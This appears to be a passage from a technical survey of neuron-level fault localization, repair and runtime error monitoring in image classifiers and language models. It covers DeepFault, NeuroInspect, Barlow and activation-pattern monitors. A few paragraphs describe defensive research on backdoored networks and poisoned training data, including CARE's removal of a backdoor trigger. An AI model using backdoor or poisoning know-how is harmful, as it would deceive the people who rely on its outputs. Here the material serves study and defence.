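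DeepFault treats neurons as the lines and labelled images as the tests. A neuron counts as active if its activation exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. For each neuron in the hidden layers, which are those between the input and the output, Eniser and colleagues keep four counts and call them the neuron's hit spectrum. This is the hit spectrum of a neuron that is active on 40 of 50 errors and on 95 of 950 correct predictions:

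| | Network wrong | Network right |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | *a* = 40 | *c* = 95 |
| Neuron inactive | *b* = 10 | *d* = 855 |

### Tarantula, Ochiai and D*

Three formulas from software testing turn these counts into a suspiciousness score:

Tarantula = (*a* / (*a* + *b*)) / (*a* / (*a* + *b*) + *c* / (*c* + *d*))

Ochiai = *a* / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*))

D* = *a*³ / (*b* + *c*)

The neuron is active on 80% of errors and 10% of correct predictions, so its Tarantula score is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 0.89. A neuron that is active equally often on both gets 0.5. As in the earlier table of warnings, 89% of the neuron's warnings would be right if half of all predictions were wrong, but only 30% are right at this sample's error rate of 5%.

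Ochiai uses this last figure. It multiplies the share of errors on which the neuron is active by the share of warnings that are right, then takes the square root. In the example, this gives √(0.8 × 0.296), or 0.49. Unlike Tarantula, Ochiai rises when errors become more common, even if the neuron is still active on the same share of errors and the same share of correct predictions.

D* takes the number of errors on which the neuron is active and raises it to a power. Eniser and colleagues used a power of 3, so the example neuron's score is 40³ / (95 + 10) = 64,000 / 105, or about 610. The score has no upper limit and grows with the dataset. Ten times as many images in the same proportions would make it a hundred times larger, so D* scores from different datasets aren't comparable.

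The formulas can disagree about which neuron is the most suspicious. Neuron A below is the one from the example.

| Neuron | Active on errors (of 50) | Active on correct predictions (of 950) | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 95 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 610 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 2.8 |
| C | 50 | 190 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 658 |

Tarantula ranks B first because it gives the highest score to any neuron that is active only on errors, however few. A neuron that is active on a single image out of 1,000 gets a perfect score if that image happens to be an error, so chance can easily distort the ranking. D* ranks C first because it cubes the number of errors on which a neuron is active. A neuron that is active on every image carries no information, yet D* gives it 50³ / 950, or about 132, which is far more than B's score. Ochiai falls between the two and ranks A first.

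The activation threshold matters as much as the formula. Suppose a neuron's activation is always close to 0.4 on correct predictions and close to 0.6 on errors. With a threshold of 0.5, the neuron is active only on errors, and its Tarantula score is 1. With a threshold of 0, it is always active and scores 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, it is never active, and the formula divides zero by zero. The neuron's AUROC is 1 whichever threshold is used. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) criticizes DeepFault for depending on an arbitrary threshold, but the successor it proposes also needs one, which is set at 0.

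### What happened when researchers excited the neurons

Eniser and colleagues tested DeepFault on six networks. Three were fully connected networks with 150 or 160 hidden neurons, trained to at least 95% accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The other three were convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 70.1% to 76.1% accuracy. The largest had about 1.25 million parameters. The researchers scored neurons separately for each class, which reduces confounding by class, and selected the most suspicious neurons, 1 to 10 in the MNIST networks and 10 to 50 in the CIFAR-10 networks.

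DeepFault then took images that a network had classified correctly and altered them to excite the selected neurons. For each neuron, it calculated how a small change in each pixel would affect the neuron's activation. It averaged these effects over the selected neurons and shifted the pixels accordingly, by no more than 10% of their range. An altered image that the network mislabeled counted as a new error. As a baseline, DeepFault did the same with randomly chosen neurons, spread over the layers in a similar way to the suspicious ones. This control is sensible because exciting neurons near the output tends to change more predictions.

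Hashemifar and colleagues later repeated the DeepFault test on six networks with the same layouts and accuracies. The table shows the share of images that kept their correct label when each team targeted ten neurons. Without alteration, the share would be 100%.

| Network | Tarantula (2019) | Ochiai (2019) | D* (2019) | Random (2019) | Tarantula (re-run) | Ochiai (re-run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
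| MNIST_1 | 23% | 20% | 23% | 75% | 57% | 68% |
| MNIST_2 | 40% | 23% | 26% | 86% | 72% | 69% |
| MNIST_3 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 87% | 80% | 78% |
| CIFAR_1 | 20% | 16% | 90% | 79% | 42% | 48% |
| CIFAR_2 | 47% | 47% | 100% | 84% | 63% | 62% |
| CIFAR_3 | about 62% | 88% | 92% | 91% | 93% | 99% |

In the 2019 experiments, Tarantula and Ochiai did significantly better than random selection on all six networks, but D* did so only on the MNIST networks. On CIFAR_2, the ten neurons D* selected produced no errors. Eniser and colleagues concluded that no formula was best overall.

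Some of DeepFault's advantage over random selection at ten neurons may come from choosing neurons that respond to the same thing. In MNIST_1, altering images to excite a single random neuron made the network misclassify 41% of them, so producing errors this way doesn't require an unusual neuron. With ten random neurons the figure fell to 25%, probably because a pixel change that raises one neuron's activation often lowers another's, and the effects partly cancel in the average. Suspicious neurons tend to become more active together. In the MNIST networks, images altered to excite only the most suspicious neuron also raised the activation of the top ten in 78% to 90% of cases, depending on the formula.

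Tarantula also changed the CIFAR-10 images about a third more than random selection did, summed over all pixels. The larger changes can't be the whole explanation, because Ochiai changed the images slightly less than random selection did and still left only 16% of the CIFAR_1 images correctly labelled.

Both formulas had weaker effects on every network in the re-run. The re-run used all the correctly classified test images, whereas Eniser and colleagues averaged over 100 altered images per setting. Its networks also used ReLU, while the originals used a variant that lets a small part of negative sums through. Either difference might have weakened the effects, or the 2019 networks might have been unusually easy to fool. Hashemifar and colleagues didn't include random neurons for comparison, so we can't tell whether DeepFault's selection would have done better than random selection in their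 networks.

They tried a fourth formula, Barinel, which is the share of warnings that are right. Its DeepFault results match Tarantula's to the last decimal. Because both formulas rank neurons by the ratio of their two activation rates, they always select the same neurons from the same data, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

### No test on natural errors

Eniser and colleagues scored the neurons on the test images, then altered images from the same set. They never checked whether the suspicious neurons would be more active on the network's mistakes in new, unaltered photographs or digits, and none of the six research questions in *DeepFault* covers this.

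The artificial errors can't fill this gap. They show that certain pixel changes can both raise a neuron's activation and change the predicted label, but natural mistakes may have other causes that don't activate the neuron.

The missing test would be simple to run on a held-out half of the test images, but there would be few errors to test on. MNIST_1 makes about 340 errors on the 10,000 test images, or about 34 per class. With 34 errors and 966 correct predictions, the best of 150 independent noise neurons would have an expected AUROC of about 0.63 by chance, and splitting the data would make the problem worse. *DeepFault* is therefore evidence that the search can be carried out and that some of the selected neurons influence the output, but it doesn't establish that any of them indicates whether a prediction is correct.

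### Does activity during errors mean bad training?

Eniser and colleagues go further and argue that neurons active mainly during errors probably have badly adjusted weights. They consider this confirmed because exciting those neurons causes new errors.

A well-trained neuron could produce the same results. Suppose a neuron in a digit classifier detects the horizontal stroke at the top of a 7. Among images of the digit 1, it will be active mainly on those with a long upper stroke, which the network is most likely to misread as 7s, so DeepFault will rate it as suspicious for the class of 1s. Altering an ordinary 1 to excite the neuron will add something like the stroke, and the network may then answer 7. The neuron would meet both of DeepFault's criteria for bad training even though it detects the stroke correctly. To tell whether a neuron is badly trained, a developer would need to see what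 it responds to, which later tools such as NeuroInspect try to show.

The analogy with software is also weaker than it seems, because a programmer can compare a line of code with its intended behavior, but nobody specified what a particular neuron should compute. In *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) ask whether a network that misbehaves can be said to contain a fault, since people expect trained networks to make some mistakes. Hashemifar and colleagues likewise accept that a misclassification doesn't necessarily imply a bug.

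Eniser and colleagues write that identifying "a single defective neuron" has "limited value" because a network's output combines the contributions of many neurons, so DeepFault selects a set. Their results complicate this a little, since exciting only the neuron ranked highest by Ochiai in MNIST_1 left 16% of images correctly labelled, slightly fewer than exciting the top ten. But a neuron that can change many predictions when excited isn't necessarily the source of the network's ordinary mistakes.

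A more direct test of bad training would be to adjust the suspicious neurons' weights and see whether this reduces errors more than adjusting other neurons' weights does. *DeepFault* leaves repair to future work.

### Repairing the neurons

Later researchers did attempt repairs, but chose what to repair differently. In *NNrepair*, Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) look for patterns of active and inactive neurons that are typical of correct predictions in each class. When the network misclassifies an image, they suspect the neurons that depart from the pattern for the image's true class. In their worked example, one neuron is off and another is on for every correctly labelled input of one class, but both are on for a misclassified input. Changing a single weight from −1.5 to −1.9 switches the first neuron off for that input and corrects the label, without changing the other predictions.

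NNrepair's benefit on real networks depended heavily on the kind of error. It improved accuracy by up to 45.56 percentage points on poisoned data, where an attacker had tampered with the training examples, and by up to 10.40 points on images altered to fool the network. Overall accuracy on ordinary data improved by only 0.20 points. This may be because an attack can leave a fault in a few places, whereas ordinary mistakes have many different causes. Another possible reason is that the method is poor at finding the neurons behind ordinary mistakes.

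Sohn and colleagues had more success with Arachne, a tool that considers only the weights leading into the final layer. It selects the weights that contribute most to the output and to which the error is most sensitive, then searches for better values. Arachne reduced the most frequent type of confusion in a CIFAR-10 classifier by 27.5%, without additional training data. The researchers describe the result as a trade-off between specific behaviours, not a general improvement in accuracy.

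Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, argue that repairing a network requires finding the neurons that cause a defect, and that correlation isn't enough to identify them. Their method, CARE, sets each neuron to different values and estimates how much the unwanted behaviour changes. It then adjusts the weights of the 10% of neurons with the largest effects. They tested CARE on networks with a backdoor, which makes a network give an attacker's chosen answer whenever a hidden trigger appears in the input. CARE cut the attack's success rate from over 98% to under 1%. Intervening on neurons is better evidence of causation than counting how often they are active. But a backdoor is a well-defined defect, unlike the assorted mistakes of an ordinary classifier.

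### Moving away from single neurons

Other successors examine groups of neurons rather than individual ones. *ArchRepair* (2021) calls DeepFault an early attempt with promising results, but locates and repairs whole blocks of a network. Hashemifar and colleagues look for suspicious pathways, which are chains of neurons running through the layers. They estimate how much each neuron contributed to a prediction, then apply formulas like Tarantula to the important ones and excite the selected neurons layer by layer.

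With ten neurons per layer chosen by Tarantula, their method left 34% of the MNIST_1 images correctly labelled, compared with 57% in their re-run of DeepFault. But averaged over the formulas and the MNIST networks, it also changed pixel values by more than twice as much in total as DeepFault did, so the comparison doesn't show how much using pathways helped.

Their main result is a "fault detection rate" of 96.75%, against 89.90% for DeepFault. This rate measures how often artificial images activated the selected neurons, not the share of mistakes that a monitor would catch. On the MNIST networks, every method scored over 99% when it selected ten neurons, which is between a third and a half of each layer. The two methods also selected largely different neurons in the convolutional networks, so if some neurons do matter, at least one method must have missed many of them.

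Much of the later research on fault localization looks for mistakes made by a network's developers. *DeepLocalize* (2021), for example, looks for faults in a network's structure and contrasts this with DeepFault's search for poorly trained neurons. *An empirical study of fault localisation techniques for deep neural networks* (2025) compares tools on a benchmark that includes real faults from bug-reporting platforms. This gives the tools known faults to find, which DeepFault's evaluation lacked. But finding a bad learning rate doesn't help a user decide whether to trust a particular prediction.

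DeepInspect also counts active neurons, but it comes closer than DeepFault to a reliability indicator. *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (Tian, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a tool for customers who want to check a classifier on unlabelled images. DeepInspect groups the images by predicted class and records how often each neuron's activation exceeds 0.5 in each group. If two classes activate the neurons at very similar rates, it reports that the network may confuse them. In tests on natural errors in eight networks, some much larger than DeepFault's, an average of 72.6% of the reported confusions were real. If DeepInspect reported "skier" and "mountain", a user could treat those labels with more caution, but still wouldn't know which photographs of skiers the network had got wrong.

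## Tools that show what an error-correlated neuron responds to

A search like DeepFault's produces a list of numbered neurons. Knowing that neuron 43 is often active during errors doesn't help a developer much until someone works out what the neuron responds to. It might detect a normal feature of a difficult class, or something irrelevant that the network has wrongly learned to rely on.

The simplest approach is to run many inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most, called top-activating examples. If the top 20 photographs all show snow, the neuron probably responds to snow or to something that often appears with it, such as skis. Feature visualisation instead creates an image, starting with random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, much as DeepFault adjusted real images. The result doesn't depend on a particular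 collection of photographs, but it can be hard to interpret, especially if the neuron is polysemantic and the image mixes several things.

Other tools describe a neuron in words. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) reviews several of them. Network Dissection uses photographs in which people have labeled the objects, and looks for the word whose labeled regions best overlap with the regions that activate the neuron. MILAN trains a small language model to describe the images that activate the neuron most. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images to score how well a text matches an image, so it doesn't need labeled photographs.

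These tools work on any neuron and ignore whether the network's predictions were right. NeuroInspect and Barlow start from the network's mistakes.

### How NeuroInspect finds and draws neurons

In *NeuroInspect*, Ju, Park and Lee (2023) take mislabelled images from one class and look for the neurons whose activations would have to change for the classifier to label the images correctly. They examine the layer just before the one that computes the class scores.

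For each mistake, NeuroInspect searches for a list of numbers ω, one per neuron, to add to the activations *a*. It minimizes

CE(*h*(*a* + ω), *y*) + 0.1 |ω|₁ + 0.01 |ω|₂,

where *h* is the final layer and *y* is the correct class. The first term, the cross-entropy, falls as the network gives the correct class a higher probability. The other two terms penalize large changes, and the first of them is an L1 penalty, so it leaves most neurons unchanged. If a neuron's number is positive, the neuron wasn't active enough for the correct answer. If the number is negative, the neuron was too active.

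Ju and colleagues mention that training photographs of fireboats often include jets of water. Suppose a network fails to recognise a fireboat whose jets are off. The smallest change that corrects the prediction might be to raise the activation of a neuron that detects water jets, which would suggest that the network depends on the jets to recognise the boat.

NeuroInspect then takes the five top-ranked neurons for each mistake and counts how often each neuron appears across the mistakes in the class. Ju and colleagues inspected neurons that appeared in at least 3% of those mistakes.

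CLIP-Illusion is a form of feature visualisation developed to show what these neurons respond to. It raises the score of a chosen class along with the neuron's activation, and uses CLIP to keep the image recognisable as that class. It then hides the parts of the image that don't activate the neuron. Visualising the same neuron with different classes can separate the things it responds to. For one polysemantic neuron, the images showed long diagonal lines, round holes and animal faces.

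Ju and colleagues asked 20 members of the public and 8 computer-vision practitioners which images they found easiest to understand. The practitioners chose CLIP-Illusion 80% of the time and standard feature visualisation 3.75% of the time. The public chose CLIP-Illusion 42.7% of the time and a version without CLIP 39.9% of the time.

An image can be easy to understand and still misrepresent what a neuron responds to. The survey didn't test whether the images helped people predict when a neuron would be active. CLIP may make an image clearer by adding things it associates with the class name. Ju and colleagues report that images for the class "cornet, horn, trumpet, trump" could include Donald Trump's face. The artificial images also activated neurons more strongly than photographs did. Their average activation was 30.6 to 36.1, depending on how long the drawing process ran, compared with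 25.2 for each neuron's top three photographs.

### Correcting the mistakes

A person looks at the images and picks neurons that seem irrelevant to the class. NeuroInspect then retrains the final layer on the original training data, with an added penalty that pushes the chosen neurons to affect the class no more than they affect other classes.

Ju and colleagues first tested this on shortcuts they had put in the training data themselves. In each of five experiments, they trained a classifier on photographs in which one animal always appeared with the same object or background, then tested it on photographs of that animal without that object or background. The table compares NeuroInspect's edit with a simpler one that limits the chosen neurons' contribution to one class without considering the other classes.

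| Animal and planted shortcut | Accuracy before | After the simpler edit | After NeuroInspect's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, chair | 49.4% | 46.6% | 61.7% |
| Cat, book | 67.6% | 63.5% | 70.3% |
| Bird, sand | 58.5% | 52.0% | 77.8% |
| Dog, water | 39.2% | 43.9% | 42.4% |
| Cat, keyboard | 54.5% | 62.2% | 77.8% |

NeuroInspect's edit improved accuracy in all five experiments. But both edits targeted the neurons the search had chosen, so the comparison shows that the editing method matters, not that the search found the right neurons. Editing random neurons would have been a useful control.

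Some other evidence suggests that the neurons carried the shortcuts. Ju and colleagues used a separate tool for explaining mistakes in terms of named concepts. It ranked "chair" among the top three reasons for 82% of the mistakes on dogs before the edit, but only 4% afterwards. For birds, however, "sand" fell only from 94% to 89%, even though accuracy rose by 19 points, so much of that improvement may have had another cause.

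The gains were smaller on a standard test where 95% of the waterbirds in the training photographs appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Ju and colleagues looked at images for 30 of the network's 2,048 neurons and chose six that seemed to respond to water or forest. Editing these six raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 66.0% to 68.4%. Accuracy reached 72.4% when they also selected the saved version of the network that did best on its weaker class. A competing method that uses extra data reached 83.6%.

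NeuroInspect also improved accuracy on the worst class in two ordinary classifiers, where nobody had planted a shortcut. That accuracy rose from 33.3% to 58.3% in a flower classifier and from 43.2% to 58.0% in a food classifier, while overall accuracy fell by less than half a point in each. One of the neurons found in the flower classifier responded to a watermark on photographs of sweet peas. In the food classifier, however, giving the worst class more weight during training raised its accuracy to 53.6% without anyone looking at neurons, so NeuroInspect's advantage over reweighting was 4.4 points, less than the 14.8-point rise suggests.

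### Why a neuron that recurs may not track errors

These experiments suggest that NeuroInspect can help developers find and reduce a network's reliance on shortcuts. A user can't apply it to a new prediction, though, because its first step requires the correct label. It also examines only mistakes, so a neuron that recurs across them might behave the same way on correct predictions.

This could easily happen because of how the ranking works. Suppose a network scores "husky" one point higher than "wolf" for a photograph of a wolf. Neuron A's weight is 2 higher for "wolf" than for "husky", while neuron B's is 0.5 higher. Raising A's activation by 0.5 would close the gap, but B's would have to rise by 2. The ranking penalises large changes, so it favours A, whatever A's activation was on that photograph. If the network often mistakes wolves for huskies, A may appear near the top of the list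 every time, even if it is just as active on the wolves the network labels correctly. A developer would need to compare A's activation on right and wrong predictions before treating it as error-correlated.

### Barlow's groups of difficult images

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) describes Barlow, a tool that divides images into groups and compares their error rates, so it uses correct predictions as well as mistakes. It groups the images by features from a "robust" network, which is one trained to resist small, deliberate changes to the pixels. This network can be different from the one whose errors Barlow explains.

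Barlow fits a decision tree, which sorts images by whether a feature's activation is above or below a threshold. The simplest tree makes one split, producing two groups. In an invented example, the network gets 100 of 1,000 photographs wrong, a base error rate of 10%. The tree separates out 200 photographs with a low activation for some feature, and 60 of them are errors. This group has an error rate of 30% and an error coverage of 60%, meaning it contains 60% of all the errors. The other 800 photographs contain the remaining 40 errors, an error rate of 5%.

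Barlow shows what the feature represents by displaying the images that activate it most, heatmaps of the regions that activate it, and images altered to increase its activation. It also displays a random selection of errors from the group. If the feature in the example were a collar, the developer might conclude that the network has trouble with dogs that aren't wearing one.

A rule like this is closer to a reliability indicator than NeuroInspect's ranking, because anyone can compare a new photograph's activation with the threshold. The rule works without the true label only if the photographs in the group share a *predicted* class. The user must also run the robust network on every photograph. Because the feature can come from a different network, the rule may show only that some photographs are difficult, which is the kind of confounding Seo and colleagues found with language models.

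The Barlow study searched for groups of images in the training set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It used the training set because it contains more images and more errors than the validation set. The classifier had already learned from the training photographs, so a group's error rate may be quite different on new ones. Barlow also picks the group by searching over many features, so the group needs testing on held-out data.

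### Labelled neurons respond to other things

A label such as "snow" can accurately describe a neuron's top-activating examples but be a poor guide to what the neuron has detected in a new photograph. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, tested labels for the 64 neurons in one layer of a scene-classification network. They searched Google Images for each label and measured how often the neuron was active on photographs with and without what the label described.

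Neuron 43 had the label "central reservation", the strip that divides the two sides of a large road. It was active on 95.5% of photographs that showed one, but also on 85.0% of those that didn't. If 1% of a user's photographs showed a central reservation, knowing that the neuron was active would raise the probability that a photograph showed one from 1% to only 1.1%. Counting the neuron as active only above 60% of its maximum reduced false alarms to 2.9%.

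Combining neurons also helped. One neuron labelled "skyscraper" was active on 99.4% of photographs of skyscrapers and 54.9% of other photographs. Requiring four such neurons to be active at once reduced these figures to 80.6% and 13.1%.

Dalal and colleagues define a neuron's "error margin" as the share of unrelated photographs that activate it. They treat this as the chance that a detection is wrong, but that chance also depends on how common what the neuron detects is in the photographs. Their "buffet" neuron exceeded 20% of its maximum activation on 12.4% of photographs without a buffet. If 10 of 1,000 photographs showed buffets and the neuron detected all 10, it would also exceed that threshold on about 123 of the other 990, so about 92% of its detections would be wrong.

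The error margins also varied between datasets. In ADE20K, the dataset used to train the network, the same "buffet" neuron was active on 25.8% of photographs without a buffet, twice the rate on Google Images. The researchers had expected rates on ADE20K to be no higher than on Google Images. At this threshold, the ADE20K rates were significantly lower for only 15 of the 33 labels tested.

### Testing explanations of language-model neurons

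Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found similar problems with written explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. OpenAI researchers had used GPT-4, a much more capable model, to explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on pieces of text, then comparing the predictions with the real activations. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8, which only 0.6% of neurons reached.

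One test of neuron explanations used sentences written to contain words that fitted each explanation, and other sentences that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the words that fitted its explanation, and only 50% of the words that activated it fitted the explanation. A neuron explained as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

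The high scores were misleading because they came from only ten pieces of text per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about half the words it covers, but it would probably get a perfect score because "2001" is so rare that five random pieces of text are unlikely to contain it. Among the 300 explanations, the original score had almost no relationship with performance on the new test (a correlation of −0.1).

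Huang and colleagues also swapped neurons' activations between inputs to see whether the output changed as the explanations implied. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random.

### Most of a neuron's effect lies outside its top activations

A neuron's few strongest activations can be unrepresentative of the rest, even if a label describes them perfectly. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron in an image classifier to zero in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of how far its probabilities are from the correct answers) changed on each of 50,000 photographs. The 100 photographs that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for 1.5% of its total effect on average. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. Strong activations had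 more effect per photograph but were too rare to account for most of the total.

Looking only at the top examples can mislead someone about neuron 136, which responded to snow and skiing at high activations but to dog-like animals at lower ones. A warning based on the neuron may use a threshold well below its highest activations. If the threshold flagged the top 10% of the 50,000 photographs, the top 100 would make up only 2% of the 5,000 warnings. A user might read the warning as "snow" when most of the flagged photographs showed something else.

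Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, with weights chosen to predict its activation on all photographs rather than just the top ones. Evaluations also need to cover all photographs, because the common practice of checking a label against only the top-activating ones can't reveal whether the neuron ignores others that the label describes. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reports that many common scores stay the same even after massive changes to the data recording which concepts are present.

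*Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the final version of Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues' crowdsourcing study, estimates that paying people to check one neuron's label against 50,000 photographs would cost about $600. To reduce the cost, the researchers selected the photographs likely to be most informative and corrected for the uneven sampling. They compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, with three people judging each of 180 photographs per neuron.

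The best method was Oikarinen and Weng's, but its labels had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the neurons' activations. A correlation of 0.2 means that the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in activation. The true correlation may be somewhat higher, since the raters made mistakes about 23% of the time and the correction for this was only approximate. A yes-or-no label also can't match an activation that varies continuously. Oikarinen and Weng's method did best even when limited to one concept per neuron. Newer methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they still focused on top activations and produced overly specific descriptions.

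### The interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, describe how a careful reading of the top examples from one dataset can give a convincing but wrong answer. They ran a large set of sentences through BERT, chose a neuron in its final layer and read the sentences that activated it most. These sentences seemed to share a pattern that gave the neuron a clear meaning, but sentences from a different dataset suggested another meaning. They found that this effect was general and reproducible in BERT, and called it an "interpretability illusion".

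Bolukbasi and colleagues give two reasons for it: a typical dataset contains only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and BERT's activations have a complicating geometry. Each sentence's activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions, where a neuron's activation is the point's position along one direction. Moving in that direction may correspond to the same concept everywhere in the space, only in a small region, or only among the sentences of one dataset. They call these global, local and dataset-level concept directions.

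A neuron can seem to have a meaning that holds only within one dataset. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a neuron's activation is the sum of two signals, one for dates and one for direct speech. An encyclopedia contains many dates but hardly any speech, so its top-activating sentences will all contain dates. In a collection of novels, the top sentences will mostly be dialogue. A researcher who used only the encyclopedia would label the neuron "dates", and testing the label on held-out sentences from the same encyclopedia would seem to confirm it. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend using several datasets, not just more examples from one.

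The same could happen to an error-correlated neuron that a developer labels using data similar to the training data. Suppose an image classifier makes many mistakes on snowy scenes, and a neuron that resembles neuron 136 is active on them. The developer labels the neuron "snow" and tells users to be careful when it is active. A user with photographs of a city in summer will get warnings on pictures of dogs, which the classifier may label correctly.

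A neuron could keep predicting errors even if everyone misunderstood what it responded to. But users who have no graded answers from a new setting may have to rely mostly on their understanding of the neuron to judge whether its warnings still work there. If they believe that the neuron detects snow and that snow makes the classifier fail, they can argue that its warnings should remain useful wherever there is snow. If the neuron actually detects something else, they lose that reason to trust its warnings.

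Users can at least check the neuron's label without knowing any correct answers. They can run the network on photographs from the new setting and look at examples from the whole range of the neuron's activations, especially near the warning threshold. If the photographs no longer fit the label, the original reason for trusting the warning no longer applies. If they do fit, the neuron probably still responds to the same thing, but the network may no longer make mistakes on it.

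## Pairs, patterns and whole layers as warning signs in image classifiers

Reading several neurons together can give a more dependable warning than reading one. Requiring four skyscraper neurons to be active at once sharply reduced their false alarms, and in the brightness example only the difference between two neurons revealed the errors. Researchers have tried this on image classifiers using pairs of neurons, the on-off pattern of a layer, and all of a layer's activations. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used networks that were small even for that time. The methods generally detected unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary mistakes.

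### Pairs that are rarely active together

Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2022), in *Node co-activations as a means of error detection*, counted pairs of neurons that are seldom active on the same input. They reasoned that neurons in a trained network tend to work in groups, so an image that activates an unusual combination may be one the network can't handle. For neurons *n* and *m*, they calculated

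rate(*n*, *m*) = (training images on which both are active) / (training images on which *n* is active).

Suppose *n* is active on 1,000 training images, *m* on 100, and both on 20. Then rate(*n*, *m*) is 2% and rate(*m*, *n*) is 20%. If "rare" means below 5%, the pair is rare in the first direction only. For each new image, the monitor counts how many rare pairs are active.

The researchers trained four networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes, and left one class out of each network's training. The 10,000 test images therefore included 1,000 from a class the network had never seen. The table gives the average number of rare pairs per image for the three convolutional networks, with the median in brackets.

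| Class left out of training | Correct predictions | Errors on trained classes | Images of the missing class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle boots | 39,026 (9,380) | 40,490 (13,811) | 115,803 (85,318) |
| Ankle boots, with no output for them | 26,221 (4,547) | 28,799 (7,165) | 77,398 (49,563) |
| Shirts | 38,167 (11,702) | 33,424 (11,950) | 42,831 (15,506) |

Counts this large are possible only if each position in a filter's map is treated as a separate neuron, which gives each network more than 10,000 neurons. The fourth network was much smaller and fully connected, and no image activated more than one rare pair in it. A rare pair was active on 1.6% of correct predictions, 2.6% of errors and 4.2% of images of the missing class.

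Pictures of ankle boots activated about three times as many rare pairs as correctly classified images did. In the same two networks, misclassified images from trained classes activated only 4% and 10% more than correctly classified images. In the network trained without shirts, errors activated fewer rare pairs on average than correct predictions, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The signal for shirts was also weak, probably because they resemble the T-shirts, pullovers and coats in that network's training data.

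In the first network, the median number of rare pairs activated was 47% higher for errors than for correct predictions, but the two groups overlap too much for a useful threshold. The highest count in that network, 739,477, came from a correct prediction, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging that image would catch no errors.

Myllyaho and colleagues conclude that rare pairs could help detect a gradual change in the incoming data, because their average count would rise as unfamiliar images became more common. They consider the method less suitable for catching individual mistakes. They also suggest looking for the pairs that best indicate errors, instead of treating all rare pairs alike. That search would be very prone to finding pairs that match the errors only by chance, since 10,000 neurons form about 100 million ordered pairs and the first network made only 735 errors on trained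 classes.

### Patterns the network has produced before

An earlier method uses the pattern of which neurons in a layer are on, meaning their activation is above zero, and which are off. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, ran the training images through a trained network again and recorded this pattern in one layer near the output. For each class, they stored the pattern of every image the network had classified correctly.

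When the network labels a new image, the monitor compares the image's neuron pattern with those stored for the predicted class. It gives a warning if every stored pattern is more than a chosen Hamming distance γ away, meaning that each differs from the new pattern on more than γ neurons.

Suppose the layer has six neurons and the monitor has stored three patterns for "stop sign". The network labels two new images "stop sign", and their patterns are 110101 and 001101.

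| Stored pattern | Distance from 110101 | Distance from 001101 |
|---|---|---|
| 110100 | 1 | 4 |
| 110110 | 2 | 5 |
| 100100 | 2 | 3 |

With γ = 0, the monitor warns about both images because neither pattern matches exactly. With γ = 1 or 2, it warns only about the second, and with γ = 3 it accepts both. The monitor quickly becomes more permissive as γ increases. Of the 64 possible patterns for six neurons, it would accept 3 at γ = 0, 16 at γ = 1, 38 at γ = 2 and 56 at γ = 3.

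Cheng and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The MNIST classifier misclassified 1.19% of its validation images, and the GTSRB classifier misclassified 3.27%.

| Dataset | γ | Images that caused a warning | Warnings that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| GTSRB | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
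| GTSRB | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| GTSRB | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| GTSRB | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The MNIST monitor's warnings were clearly related to ordinary mistakes. At γ = 2, an image that caused a warning was about 27 times as likely to be an error as an image chosen at random. Raising γ made the warnings more precise, but the monitor then missed most errors. The percentages match a set of 10,000 images with 119 errors, of which the monitor caught 82 at γ = 0, 44 at γ = 1 and 19 at γ = 2. The strictest setting, γ = 0, caught 69% of the errors but also raised 684 false alarms.

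The traffic-sign figures are less certain. The monitor covered only the stop sign and 21 of the layer's 84 neurons, and the percentages are consistent with a set of only 240 images. If there were 240 images, the 54.54% in the last row means 6 errors among 11 warnings, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 83%. The researchers also used validation images to decide how far to raise γ, so the results for the chosen settings may slightly overstate the monitor's performance.

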